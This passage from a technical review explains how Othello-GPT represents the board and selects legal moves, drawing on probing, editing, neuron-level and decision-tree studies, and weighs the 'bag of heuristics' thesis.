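The edits would prove little if every accurate probe gave effective ones. Brodjian and colleagues tested this by training the same architecture on games with simpler rules. In two of their variants, a player may place a disc on any empty square next to one of their own discs. In two, discs never change colour. They measured each linear probe by its skill, the share of a simple baseline's errors that it avoids:

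| Rules | Probe skill | Edit Index, linear probe | Edit Index, overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, with flips | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flips | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

With standard placement and no flips, every game fills the same checkerboard pattern, so the square alone determines the colour of its disc. A probe can read the colours perfectly, even from an untrained network, but the trained network can predict moves without representing colour separately from occupancy. Changing the colour that the probe reads has no effect on the predicted moves. Editing can therefore fail even where probing succeeds, which makes successful edits under the standard rules more convincing.

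A failed edit is harder to interpret. In the game with adjacent placement and no flips, the legal moves depend on the colours of the discs, so the network must use the colours in some form. Brodjian and colleagues found that overwriting failed in this game when they fitted it to positions from the whole game, but reached +0.86 when they fitted it only to the move at which they made the edit. The overwriting fitted to that one move stopped working at moves where the other player was next.

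A successful edit lasts for only one prediction, because the network starts again from the original move list at the next move. Brodjian and colleagues demonstrated this with a network of the same size in Rayworld, a simulation of two moving discs seen through rays. One step after an edit, the Edit Index dropped from +0.61 to −0.63. The change persisted only after they rewrote the earlier frames to agree with it. They could do this because the discs move in straight lines, which makes their past positions easy to calculate.

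## How attention heads and neurons work out the board

Othello-GPT has only eight blocks, too few to update a stored board after every move. Yet linear probes classify over 99% of squares correctly after block 5, mostly at positions far more than eight moves into the game. Researchers can explain fairly well how the network works out which squares are empty, but they know much less about how it tells the mover's discs from the opponent's, which Nanda considered the real problem.

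### Why the network cannot simply replay the game

Replaying a game means applying the same update again and again,

$$B_t=f(B_{t-1},\text{move}_t),$$

where $B_t$ is the board after *t* moves and *f* places a disc and turns over the ones it flanks. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, explain why transformers struggle with this kind of calculation. Information moves up to later blocks and forward to later positions, but never back down to earlier blocks. Each state must therefore appear at least one block deeper than the state it depends on. An exact replay would use up Othello-GPT's eight blocks after eight moves, and Nanda and colleagues note that a full game would take 60 layers.

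In the running example, Black's move to D3 turns D4 black because White's C4 had just turned it white. Suppose block 3 contained a flip calculator, a group of neurons that uses the board before a move to compute which discs the move flips. For D3, its input would have to include the fact that C4 had flipped D4. But block 3 computes the flips for C4 and D3 at the same time, and its heads can copy only what the residual stream at C4 contained on entering the block. The calculator can therefore never use its own results for earlier moves. It has to rely on what blocks 0 to 2 computed about the board at C4, which can only be an estimate deep into a game.

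Some calculations have a shortcut that reaches the final state without computing all the earlier ones. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) shows that a transformer can combine steps in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, so the required depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Six rounds of pairing would cover 59 moves, so depth alone does not rule out an exact solution. Width is the difficulty, because to combine two moves before knowing the board, the network would have to represent their joint effect on every possible board, and Othello has about 10<sup>28</sup> positions. The network could instead process about eight moves in each of its eight blocks. Without some way to exploit the structure of the game, this would take a width on the order of 60<sup>8</sup>, or more than 10<sup>14</sup>, while Othello-GPT has 2,048 neurons per block. Mozer and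 colleagues add that proving a shallow solution exists does not show that training can find it.

After block 0, an exact replay would have covered only one move, but the probes of Hazineh and colleagues already classify 90.8% of squares correctly across whole games. The network must therefore do something other than replay as many moves as it can. Maar (2025) found in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* that, at every depth, the probes are very accurate up to a certain move in the game and less accurate after it. Each block thus seems to work with a board that is reliable for early moves and approximate for later ones.

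Because predictions at later moves use vectors computed at earlier ones, training can lead the network to compute features at one move that are useful only for predicting later moves. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) calls this pre-caching and gives it as one reason why Othello-GPT represents the board. Pre-caching would help explain why the network represents discs that don't affect the next move. In a retrained network, probes recovered the features that matter for the next move better than those that don't, and the gap widened with depth, as one would expect if the last blocks mainly compute the immediate prediction.

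### How the network finds empty squares

Whether a square is empty depends only on which tokens have appeared, not on their order, so the depth problem does not arise. The network only needs to collect the earlier tokens, which its attention heads can do in block 0.

Nanda and colleagues tested this on the weights themselves. For each first-block head *h*, they computed the vector that it would copy to a later position after a move *m*,

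$$\text{played}_h(m)=E_m V_h O_h,$$

where $E_m$ is the move's embedding, $V_h$ the matrix that compresses it to 64 numbers and $O_h$ the one that expands it again. They compared this vector with the probe's direction for "empty" on the same square. If the heads report that someone has played there, the two should point in opposite directions. The cosine similarity averaged −0.862 over the 60 squares, where −1 would mean exactly opposite. This explains why the accuracy of the probe for empty squares jumps from 76.8% to 98.9% across the first attention layer, before any neuron has acted.

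They also checked the activations, using 4,569 partial games that contained the move A4 and copies in which another legal move replaced it. They measured how much each first-block head changed the probability that A4 was empty. Different heads responded depending on which player had moved to A4.

*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* traces the mechanism further, first for B3 in a single game and then for other squares and games. It finds that the network uses separate mechanisms for the latest move and for earlier moves. Block 0 has one neuron for each of the 60 playable squares that fires only when the latest move is to that square (neuron 1442 for B3). The move token's own embedding activates these neurons, with little help from the attention heads, and each neuron pushes the residual stream away from "empty" for its square.

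Attention heads supply the earlier moves. Head 2 (counting from 0) mostly copies from one move back, and head 3 from two moves back. Heads 0 and 7 spread their attention over moves an odd number of steps back, and head 6 over moves an even number of steps back. The researcher confirmed in a number of games what heads 2 and 3 do, but inferred the roles of the others from their attention patterns.

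The attention layer was unreliable on the square of the latest move, which may account for much of the 1.1% error before the neurons act, since one square is 1.6% of the board. It is less clear why the network uses 60 neurons to pass on information the embedding could have marked directly. The researcher suggests that the network has spare capacity and stores the information twice. Another possible reason is dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Nanda points out that Othello-GPT was trained with dropout and that dropout encourages redundancy.

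### Heads that follow one player

Because the players take turns, odd and even distances separate one player's moves from the other's. Nanda and colleagues found the same two groups of heads in block 0, which alternate between attending to odd and even moves. They took this as a further sign that the network works with "mine" and "theirs" rather than colours.

The relative encoding explains why the network would need such heads, since an unflipped disc changes label with every move. If $m_s(q)$ is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "theirs" on square *q* after move *s*, and nobody passes, then for such a disc

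$$m_t(q)=(-1)^{t-s}\,m_s(q).$$

A head that attends only to moves an even number of steps back can copy ownership as it is, while one that attends to moves an odd number of steps back has to reverse it. If one head attended equally to both, the two signals would cancel. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) traces a case in which heads copy ownership from earlier moves this way.

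Hazineh and colleagues sorted all the heads of their retrained eight-block network by the moves they attend to. The table gives the percentage of each type, with the blocks renumbered from 0:

| Block | One player's moves | Only the first or most recent moves | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.5 | 0.0 | 37.5 |
| 1 | 75.0 | 0.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 87.3 | 12.5 | 0.2 |
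| 5 | 87.4 | 0.0 | 12.6 |
| 6 | 21.7 | 28.8 | 49.5 |
| 7 | 26.7 | 49.2 | 24.2 |

Most heads are player-specific up to block 5, after which only a minority are. Edits to the model's board representation also stop working at this point, which is consistent with the board being largely complete by then. The heads attend to moves throughout the game in early blocks, but only to the nearest moves in later ones.

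Maar found that the attention patterns of the original network hardly depend on the game. Over 200 games, the attention weights had an average variance of 0.0007. Each head therefore takes nearly the same weighted average of past positions every time, instead of selecting the moves that affected a particular square. Anything that makes one past move count more than another for a given square must come from the vectors the head copies.

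Fixed attention patterns may also help explain why the network makes more mistakes after a pass. After an unrecorded pass, the moves an even number of steps back no longer all belong to the same player. A head with a fixed pattern would mix the two players' moves, and other parts of the network would have to correct for it.

### A direction for discs that have just changed hands

Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes to detect which discs the latest move had flipped. Few discs flip on any one move, so a probe that always answered "not flipped" would have high accuracy. They therefore used the F1 score, which combines the share of reported flips that are real with the share of real flips that the probe reports. Assuming that these results, like those for "mine" and "theirs", start after block 0, the scores were:

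| After block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score (%) | 74.8 | 85.8 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 96.4 | 97.1 | 96.8 | 96.3 |

The network also makes some use of this information, since edits with the "flipped" direction change its predicted moves.

The network's representation of flips was unexpected. Flips are the difference between one board and the next, so they are useful to a program that updates a stored board, but a transformer has no stored board to update. Nanda and colleagues called this feature a hint about the rest of the circuit.

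Nanda's first study contained a similar hint. In one position, the MLP layers added almost nothing to the "mine" and "theirs" directions of most squares, but strongly affected a stripe of discs the opponent had just captured. Nanda suggested that the neurons might compute captures and the heads might then collect the results from earlier moves.

Individual neurons respond to flips, though not all in the same way. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* searched for neurons that fire when a move flips the disc on G2 and examined the four best matches. Two marked G2 as "theirs", the correct label for a disc that has just been flipped. The other two had different effects related to G2.

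### A neuron with a rule of thumb

The case study *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* gives the most detailed account of a neuron that assigns ownership. It begins with the sixth move of one game, where the probe gives C4 about equal chances of being "mine" and "theirs" after block 0 and correctly classifies it as "theirs" after block 1. Most of this change comes from the MLP in block 1, where neuron 421 (L1N421) makes one of the largest contributions. Whenever the neuron fires, it pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

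When A4 is the latest move and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron marks B4, C4 and D4, the three squares directly below A4, as "theirs". It does this regardless of the colours of the discs or whether another disc of the mover's colour closes the line. Cao and colleagues describe the neuron as part of a circuit for the flanking rule, but its condition is much looser than flanking.

The rule is still often right. After a move to A4, "theirs" means belonging to the player who just moved. Discs on B4 and C4 are "theirs" if the move flipped them or if they already belonged to that player. The rule fails for them only when they belong to the other player and the move does not flip them, for example because it flanks discs along row A or a diagonal instead.

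The study examined 50 games. In 37 of them, both B4 and C4 were "theirs" after A4. The other 13 show what the neuron checks:

- In six games, B4 or C4 was empty, and the neuron stayed silent.
- In seven games, both were occupied but at least one was "mine", and the neuron fired anyway, pushing the board representation in the wrong direction.

It therefore fired 44 times and was right about B4 and C4 in 84% of those cases.

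The researcher also traced the inputs to L1N421. The embedding of A4 and neuron 260 in block 0, which detects moves to A4, both activate it. The check on B4 works by a double negative. Neuron 377 in block 0 fires when A4 comes before B4 in the move list, and it suppresses L1N421. If B4 comes first, heads 1, 4 and 5 of block 0 carry a strong negative signal from that move, which silences neuron 377 and lets L1N421 fire. The researcher presumed that a similar mechanism checks C4 but did not look for it.

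This circuit explains only part of the change, even in the original example. L1N421 supplied about 37% of the shift in C4 towards "theirs", and about 60% of that neuron's activation came from the move to A4 through the embedding and neuron 260. Multiplying these shares attributes about 22% of the shift to the circuit, in line with the study's estimate of 20–25%. Two other neurons in block 1 supplied another 30%. Like L1N421, they fire rarely and push several squares below A4 towards "theirs".

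### How later blocks correct the board

In the seven games where L1N421 misfired, the network still arrived at the correct board state. The study counted a square as settled once the probe gave "mine" or "theirs" a probability above 0.8. The affected squares settled on the correct label after block 1 in one game, block 3 in four and block 4 in two. The probe first read some of them as "theirs", then as uncertain, and finally as "mine".

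In many games, the probe's reading of a square rises and falls over blocks 0 to 4 before it settles. One would expect this if the network adds up many pieces of evidence that are usually but not always right. Each head and neuron can only add to the residual stream, but a later one can outweigh an earlier mistake.

Linear probes trained at different depths have similar directions, so the model's blocks appear to revise a shared representation of the board instead of each building its own. Nanda and colleagues call this iterative refinement.

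The network doesn't always finish correcting its board by the last block. Nanda and colleagues found that this board becomes less accurate towards the end of the game, and that in a growing share of late positions no block has all 64 squares right. They could not tell whether the network fails to compute these boards or doesn't need them because it can find the last legal moves more simply. Cao and colleagues found that the probability of an illegal move also increases during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. This may be because the chain of flips gets longer, but passes also become more common late in the game.

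### The Previous Color Circuit

L1N421 reacts to the latest move. The network also needs to know who owned each disc before that move, and Maar proposed that the player-specific heads supply this by copying ownership from earlier positions. Maar calls the mechanism the Previous Color Circuit. Written as a formula, the idea is roughly

$$\hat m_t(q)=\sum_{s<t}A_{t-s}\,(-1)^{t-s}\,g_s(q)\,m_s(q).$$

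Here $\hat m_t(q)$ is the heads' combined estimate for square *q*, $A_{t-s}$ is the attention they give to a move $t-s$ steps back, and $(-1)^{t-s}$ corrects for whose turn it was. The factor $g_s(q)$ is larger if move *s* flipped the disc on *q*. Recent moves get more attention and flips get more weight, so the estimate mostly reflects who owned the disc after its last flip.

In one of Maar's examples, the probe reads D3 as "theirs" at position 19 when the vector enters block 1. The attention heads change this to "mine", drawing mainly on position 16, where the network had registered that a move flipped D3. A disc that has just been flipped is "theirs", and it becomes "mine" three moves later because the labels swap every turn. The heads' correction is therefore right for the board before the latest move. That move flips D3 again, which neuron 1411 in block 1 detects, and the MLP changes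 the reading back to "theirs".

The reading thus changes twice within a block, first when the heads restore the board as it stood before the latest move, and then when the neurons apply that move. This is very close to one step of a replay, except that every block does it for all 59 positions at once, starting from estimates that the previous block has improved. That would explain why each block extends the part of the game for which the board is reliable. The heads also average over roughly the last ten moves instead of relying on the previous one, which lets them correct mistakes. In the example, the network had the wrong colour for D3 at position 18, but the flip recorded at position 16 outweighed it.

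Maar tested the idea on 64,000 games by keeping only the parts of the residual stream along the "mine", "theirs" and "flipped" directions, plus the average vector, and passing these through the attention layers. Maar then used probes to compare the output with that of the full attention layers on occupied squares. The two agreed on 81.8% of squares overall and on up to 97% for some combinations of block, position and square. With the "flipped" direction alone, agreement was 76.8%.

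The small difference between 81.8% and 76.8% makes sense because a flip already determines ownership. The disc belongs to the player who flipped it, so its current label can be worked out by counting the moves since then, provided that nobody has flipped it again or passed. The "flipped" feature is therefore useful in a network without a stored board, because later positions can use it to identify which past moves matter for a square. Different heads do this for different regions of the board.

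The agreement rates measure how well a simplified input reproduces the attention layers' output, not how often the result matches the real board. Random guessing between "mine" and "theirs" would agree about half the time. Maar considers the circuit a rough approximation of something more complicated.

### A failed theory of flips

Maar also tried to explain how the neurons compute flips. Neuron 1411 appeared to detect a move to H7, G6 or F5 that flips every disc along the diagonal up to an opposing disc on C2. Maar generalised this into a set of rules, each specifying a square with one of the opponent's discs, a direction, and a run of one to six of the mover's discs to be flipped before that square.

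Maar assigned a neuron to a rule if its activation over 10,000 games was, on average, at least 0.17 higher when the rule applied. Most rules had no neurons or only a handful. Maar then left the neurons assigned to the rules that applied to the current move unchanged and replaced every other neuron's activation with its average. If the theory were right, the unchanged neurons should still have produced the same changes in the "flipped" reading. They did no better than a baseline that replaced every neuron's activation with its average, except in later blocks, where many more neurons remained active.

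Maar takes this as mild evidence against the view that individual neurons carry out interpretable rules. However, the test covered only one set of rules, and the code, which Maar had checked thoroughly on a single example, could contain an error.

The failure is compatible with neurons like L1N421. Maar's rules describe exact flips, but a neuron with a looser condition also fires when no flip occurs. The test would switch that neuron off in those cases and count the difference from the original network as an error, even though the original had made a mistake that later blocks would correct. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that a few neurons exactly compute each kind of flip than against rules of thumb in general. This fits the finding in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that neurons with clear rules are concentrated in blocks 5 and 6,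 which mostly select moves, while blocks 0 to 4 seem to build the board in a more distributed way.

### How much of the board computation is explained

The explanation of how the model tracks empty squares is nearly complete. Researchers have identified the heads and neurons involved, and the evidence from the weights is consistent with the evidence from the activations. Only the details for moves more than two steps back are conjectural.

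The explanation of "mine" and "theirs" is much better for copying than for flipping. The Previous Color Circuit reproduces about four-fifths of what the attention layers write about ownership. For flips, the best-understood circuit accounts for less than a quarter of the change in one square at one move of one game, and its rule covers three of the 64 squares. The case study includes an untested conjecture that the network combines a very large number of similar rules. Testing it would require rebuilding the board from the identified rules alone, including the ones that misfire and the ones that correct them.

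## From the board to legal moves

By about block 5, the residual stream holds a nearly complete board, which the network must turn into a score for each of the 60 moves. Researchers understand this step better than they understand how the network computes the board. Legality depends only on the discs now on the board and on whose turn it is, so the network doesn't need to work through the earlier moves again.

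### Board patterns

A board pattern consists of an empty target square, a straight run of the opponent's discs next to it, and one of the mover's own discs at the far end. In the running position, with Black to move, D3 is legal because it is empty, D4 is "theirs" and D5 is "mine". Seven patterns hold in this position, one each for B3, D3 and F3, and two each for C3 and E3.

The target square and the closing disc determine the pattern. The number of patterns is therefore the number of ordered pairs of squares that lie in line with at least one square between them. A line of *n* squares contains (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2) such pairs. Adding up the 16 rows and columns, the two long diagonals and the four diagonals of each length from three to seven gives

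$$16\cdot 42+2\cdot 42+4\,(30+20+12+6+2)=1{,}036.$$

Each playable square is the target of 15 to 18 patterns, with the most at the corners. The total also includes 76 patterns whose target is one of the four centre squares. These squares are never empty, so only the other 960 patterns can make a move legal.

If the states of squares are directions in the residual stream, a single neuron can detect a pattern. With 1 for a condition that holds and 0 for one that doesn't, a neuron for D3 could compute

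$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{empty}(D3)+\text{theirs}(D4)+\text{mine}(D5)-2\big),$$

which is 1 when all three conditions hold and 0 otherwise. The neuron can then write a vector that raises the score of D3. A longer run needs one more term for each extra disc and a correspondingly higher threshold.

### Neurons that detect patterns

The first example was neuron 1393 in block 5, which led Nanda to the relative encoding. Its input weights match the pattern in which C1 is empty, D2 is "theirs" and E3 is "mine", and it strongly raises the score of C1. But Nanda found that it also slightly raises the score of D2, which is occupied whenever the pattern holds. Almost all of the neuron's high activations came from boards with the pattern, but it did not fire on many others that had it. The pattern therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for the neuron to fire.

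*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* extends work by Lin and colleagues (2024), who searched systematically for such neurons. They counted a neuron as firing when its activation exceeded a threshold, and compared when it fired with which patterns were present in 60,000 board positions. They found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns with an F1 score above 0.99. They required all the patterns in a group to make the same move legal. Without this restriction, a neuron that always fires would count as a perfect detector of the group containing every pattern, because at least one pattern is present whenever a player can move.

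The neurons in blocks 4 to 6 that met this standard covered 75.2% of all patterns. Coverage rose to 90.6% when Lin and colleagues accepted any neuron with an F1 score above 0.9. If these percentages are out of all 1,036 patterns, including the 76 that can never occur, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the 960 patterns that can occur.

They then switched off pattern neurons in positions that contained the matching patterns. In blocks 3 to 6, this lowered the target move's probability by 1.5% on average and raised the probability of other squares by 0.03%. These appear to be percentage points, since 1.5 points divided among 59 other squares is about 0.03 each. The drop is small for a legal move, which often has a probability of around 10%, so other parts of the network must provide most of the evidence for the move.

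In the last block, however, switching off pattern neurons raised the target move's probability by 15% on average. These neurons fire when a move is legal, yet almost all of their output vectors lower that move's score.

### Why the last block lowers the scores of legal moves

Lin and colleagues suggest that this late suppression comes from training on random games, where every legal move is equally likely. The running position shows why equal probabilities are hard to produce by adding up evidence. Suppose each pattern adds 5 to the logit of its target move and all other logits are 0. C3 and E3, with two patterns each, then have logits of 10, while B3, D3 and F3 have logits of 5. After the softmax, C3 and E3 get about 49% each and the other three legal moves get 0.3% each, although all five should get 20%.

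The network would rank all the legal moves above the illegal ones, but its average loss would be 3.70, compared with 1.61 for the ideal prediction. Training therefore favours a correction that lowers the scores of moves with more evidence. This correction has to happen in the later blocks, because it depends on how much evidence the earlier blocks have added.

Dropout is another possible explanation. It encourages redundancy, which gives the network more evidence for a move than it needs, so the network has to cancel the surplus when nothing is dropped. In the position where Nanda studied neuron 1393, two neurons in the last block changed the score of C1 by +2.43 and −2.47, almost cancelling each other. When Nanda copied the activation of neuron 1393 from the original game into the altered one, large negative contributions in the last block shrank. Nanda guessed that this was a response to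 dropout.

Both explanations could be true, since the same neurons could even out the scores and remove surplus evidence. Retraining the network on random games without dropout would help tell them apart. If the suppression remained, dropout could not be its only cause. In either case, the last block may partly compensate when researchers switch off an earlier neuron, so the 1.5% drop may understate how much that neuron normally contributes.

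### Clock neurons

Lin and colleagues also found neurons, such as neuron 18 in block 0, whose activation depends mainly on the move number and hardly at all on which moves were played. They call them clock neurons and suggest that these neurons raise or lower the scores of squares according to the stage of the game. This would be a useful rule of thumb because corners cannot be legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later.

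The move number shows exactly how full the board is, even after a pass, because every listed move adds one disc. Clock neurons, which track the move number, could therefore help estimate which moves are likely to be legal, but nobody has shown that they influence predictions in this way. Some of them could instead help compute which squares are empty. If an attention head spreads its attention evenly over all earlier moves, each move's share of the output shrinks as the game goes on. Nanda speculated that the neurons in block 0 might restore this signal to a constant strength, which would require information about the move number.

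### Decision trees fitted to every neuron

The search for pattern neurons could only find rules that researchers had already specified. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* took a more general approach and fitted a decision tree to each neuron. The tree receives 320 yes-or-no facts about a position: whether each square is mine, theirs or empty, which square the latest move was to, and which discs it flipped. The tree tests at most four of these facts, one at each branch, to predict the neuron's activation.

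The researchers trained the trees on 6,000 games and measured their fit with

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i(a_i-\hat a_i)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2},$$

where $a_i$ is the neuron's activation in position *i*, $\hat a_i$ the tree's prediction and $\bar a$ the average activation. A perfect tree scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. In block 5, the trees scored above 0.7 for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Neurons with clear rules were most common in blocks 5 and 6. Linear regression restricted to a few facts fitted less well, presumably because a weighted sum cannot express that several conditions count only when they hold together.

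A neuron may follow a rule even if a tree fits it poorly. A tree can test at most four conditions before making a prediction, but a pattern with three opposing discs has five, and 440 of the 1,036 patterns are at least this long. The researchers acknowledge this limit and add that trees fitted to one neuron at a time would miss a computation spread over several neurons.

Researchers first tested whether the rules matter by replacing the well-described neurons in whole blocks, except block 7, with the outputs of their trees. The network still predicted legal moves accurately. Its performance fell sharply when the same neurons were removed or held at their average activation, especially in blocks 5 and 6. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute. However, the trees take the true board as input rather than the network's representation of it, so the test shows how the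 neurons depend on the board but not whether the rest of the network could supply that board by itself.

The second test was more specific. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two patterns with a single opposing disc, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They randomly picked one as the test pattern and used the other as a control. They rewrote each tree as an OR of ANDs, the same form as the rule for legal moves, to find the neurons that should fire for the test pattern. They then set these neurons to zero in positions from 500 games where only one of the two patterns was present.

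If the neurons detect the test pattern, the move should lose more probability when that pattern makes it legal than when the control does. The results for all squares, and for the 48 squares outside the middle 4×4, were:

| Effect on the target move | Test pattern, all squares | Control, all squares | Test pattern, 48 squares | Control, 48 squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
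| Average drop in probability (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability (% of cases) | 28.7 | 9.4 | 34.4 | 7.9 |
| Falls below 5% | 19.1 | 6.2 | 23.9 | 4.0 |
| Falls below 1% | 5.8 | 1.5 | 7.7 | 0.8 |

The neurons matter more for their own pattern. The study's abstract describes the effect as roughly five to ten times stronger than in the control, which fits the results at the two strictest thresholds for the 48 outer squares. The average drop in probability is only twice as large as in the control. Some effect on the control is expected, because one neuron can respond to several patterns that make the same move legal.

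Even for the outer squares, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability in about two-thirds of cases. The researchers conclude that the neurons behave as their trees describe, but that the network also has other ways of predicting these moves. Duplicate neurons, neurons that the trees described poorly, and compensation in the last block could all contribute.

### Legal moves before a complete board

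The network does not wait for a finished board before it starts to score moves. Researchers can see this by applying the unembedding to the residual stream after an earlier block, as if the network ended there. This technique is called the logit lens. Nanda and colleagues used it to measure how often the highest-scoring move was illegal:

| After block | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
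| Illegal top move (%) | 21.5 | 15.2 | 11.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

On a randomly initialised network, the same unembedding gave an illegal top move 85.6% of the time. The error falls steadily, with no clear point at which the network switches from computing the board to selecting moves. Lin and colleagues found that, in the early blocks, empty squares next to a disc score higher than other illegal moves. A legal move must be next to a disc, so this rough guide is useful before the network has computed the owner of every disc.

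The overlap between the two stages can mislead researchers who study single neurons. Nanda found neurons in block 4 that each seemed to mark one square as empty, which was puzzling because the network can work out the empty squares with a single attention layer. The neurons' outputs matched the unembedding vectors for the same squares even better, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9, so the neurons were probably raising the scores of moves to those squares. The probe's "empty" directions partly overlap with the unembedding vectors because only an empty square can be a legal move.

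In the second half of the game, the network often seems to compute the legal moves before it has computed the whole board. For each position, Nanda and colleagues recorded the first block after which their linear probes classified all 64 squares correctly, and the first block after which the logit lens ranked all *N* legal moves in the top *N*. From about move 30, the moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

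The network may not need all 64 squares, so Nanda and colleagues repeated the comparison with two looser standards for the board. The first required only 90% of the squares to be correct, and the second required only the discs that make the legal moves playable. The moves still came first in some late positions, possibly because the network uses shortcuts in the endgame. When few squares are empty, most of them may be legal, and it may be enough to know that a square is empty and surrounded by the mover's discs, or that it lies on the edge.

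Getting the moves right also becomes easier as the game goes on. If two of three remaining squares are legal, a network that tracks only which squares are empty will rank the legal ones in the top two a third of the time by chance. Getting the board right does not become easier in the same way. Some of the cases in which the moves come first may therefore be lucky guesses. Comparing the results with random guesses among the empty squares would show how many.

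The network still uses its board representation late in the game, whatever shortcuts it may also use. Nanda and colleagues repeated their edits on 1,000 positions after move 30, and the average error count fell from 1.988 to 0.112. They suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting moves, or that simple circuits in early blocks make an initial prediction that later blocks refine using the board. The edits rule out an endgame method that ignores who owns the discs, but the network could still use shortcuts that read only a few nearby squares, because editing one of those squares would also change the prediction.

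Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that a network may favour the parts of the board that matter for the next move. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), researchers trained a model on one million Othello games to predict moves, then fine-tuned it to output the board. It often recovered only enough of the board to calculate the legal next moves. This is compatible with the high accuracy of linear probes on Othello-GPT, because a probe shows that information about a square is available, while fine-tuning shows which information the model most readily uses for a new task.

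### The "bag of heuristics" thesis

Lin and colleagues' best guess is that Othello-GPT has learned a "bag of heuristics", many independent rules that each cover a small part of the board and are usually right. They could not rule out that the network has also learned a single compact algorithm.

Much of their case rests on how the network computes the board. The neuron L1N421 applies a loose rule about three squares below A4, and they found that it does not apply to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board. They also note that the probe's reading of a square fluctuates from block to block. The network chooses moves using separate neurons for separate squares, along with clock neurons that may encode rough expectations. It also makes mistakes that a short program would avoid, more of them late in the game, as Cao and colleagues found.

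The mistakes are weaker evidence for a bag of heuristics than they seem, because a network that followed a systematic method but had too few blocks to complete it would also make mistakes, particularly late in the game, when the chains of flips are longest. Sorting the mistakes by board position could help distinguish the two explanations. A bag of heuristics should fail on particular rare arrangements of discs, even when few flips led to them, whereas an unfinished systematic method should fail mostly on squares whose colour depends on a long chain of earlier flips.

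### Local checks in a parallel circuit

Many local checks can also make up an exact algorithm. People add binary numbers from right to left and carry a 1 where necessary. A fast electronic circuit can instead compute all the carries at once. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the digits of the two numbers at position *k*, counted from the right, the carry into position *i* is

$$c_i=\bigvee_{j<i}\Big[a_j\wedge b_j\wedge\bigwedge_{j<k<i}(a_k\vee b_k)\Big].$$

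A position receives a carry if both digits are 1 at some earlier position and at least one digit is 1 at every position in between. For eight-digit numbers, this takes 36 checks. Someone who examined the circuit one part at a time would find many local rules and no step-by-step procedure, but the circuit always adds correctly.

The rule for legal moves has the same form, an OR of ANDs, so a network with separate detectors for separate runs may still compute the rule exactly rather than approximate it. That depends on whether the detectors are accurate and together cover every pattern.

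The architecture also leaves little alternative to separate detectors. In Othello-GPT, each square has its own directions in the residual stream, and each neuron has one fixed set of weights, so a neuron that detects "theirs" on D4 and "mine" on D5 cannot also check E4 and E5 separately. A convolutional network, a design common in image recognition, could use one detector for the whole board because it applies the same weights at every position. Even a perfect solution in Othello-GPT would probably need many neurons tied to particular squares. One neuron for each of the 960 usable patterns would take up less than half of a single block.

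The architecture also limits how the network can compute the board, since eight blocks are too few to replay a game. Applying rules that are usually right and then correcting the errors may be close to the best the network can do. This makes it more plausible that the network uses a bag of heuristics, but it weakens the inference that the network failed to find a better algorithm it could have used.

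### Whether the rules have a short description

A large set of rules may still come from a compact set. In computer science, for example, a circuit can only handle inputs of one length, so adding longer numbers takes a different circuit. Computer scientists call a family of circuits uniform if a single program can generate every member. That short program is then the algorithm, although no individual circuit contains it in that form.

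By this standard, the rules for choosing moves look much like an algorithm. A few lines of code can list all 960 usable patterns and the weights that a neuron would need to detect each one. If Othello-GPT's pattern neurons closely matched this list, they would amount to the validation rule written out in full. The coverage figures suggest a close match, but the ablations show that the network also uses other mechanisms, which may not have such a simple description.

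The thesis is stronger for the board computation. L1N421 does not depend on who owns the discs on B4 and C4, and nobody has found a short program that generates both this rule and the others the network needs. The same rule has not been found elsewhere on the board, but requiring it to appear there is a harsh test. A4 is on the edge, where a new disc can flank in only five directions. If the whole arrangement were moved towards the centre, the disc could flank in eight, and the rule might be less reliable.

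A fairer test would use the symmetries of Othello. Reflecting the board across either long diagonal, or rotating it by 180 degrees, turns every legal game into another legal game. A rule that works for A4 and the squares below it therefore also works for D1 and the squares to its right, E8 and the squares to its left, and H5 and the squares above it. If the network had neurons for all four versions, its rules would have some of the regularity of a compact algorithm. Finding neurons only for the A4 version would be evidence that the network learned a collection of separate rules.

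## Finding board features with sparse autoencoders

A linear probe finds only what the researcher has labelled. When the labels were black and white, linear probes failed to find the board state in Othello-GPT, and researchers found labels that worked only after noticing a clue in a neuron's behaviour. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns without labels. It builds a large dictionary of vectors and tries to reconstruct each of the network's activations from a few of them. Researchers hope that each vector, or dictionary feature, will represent something a person can recognise.

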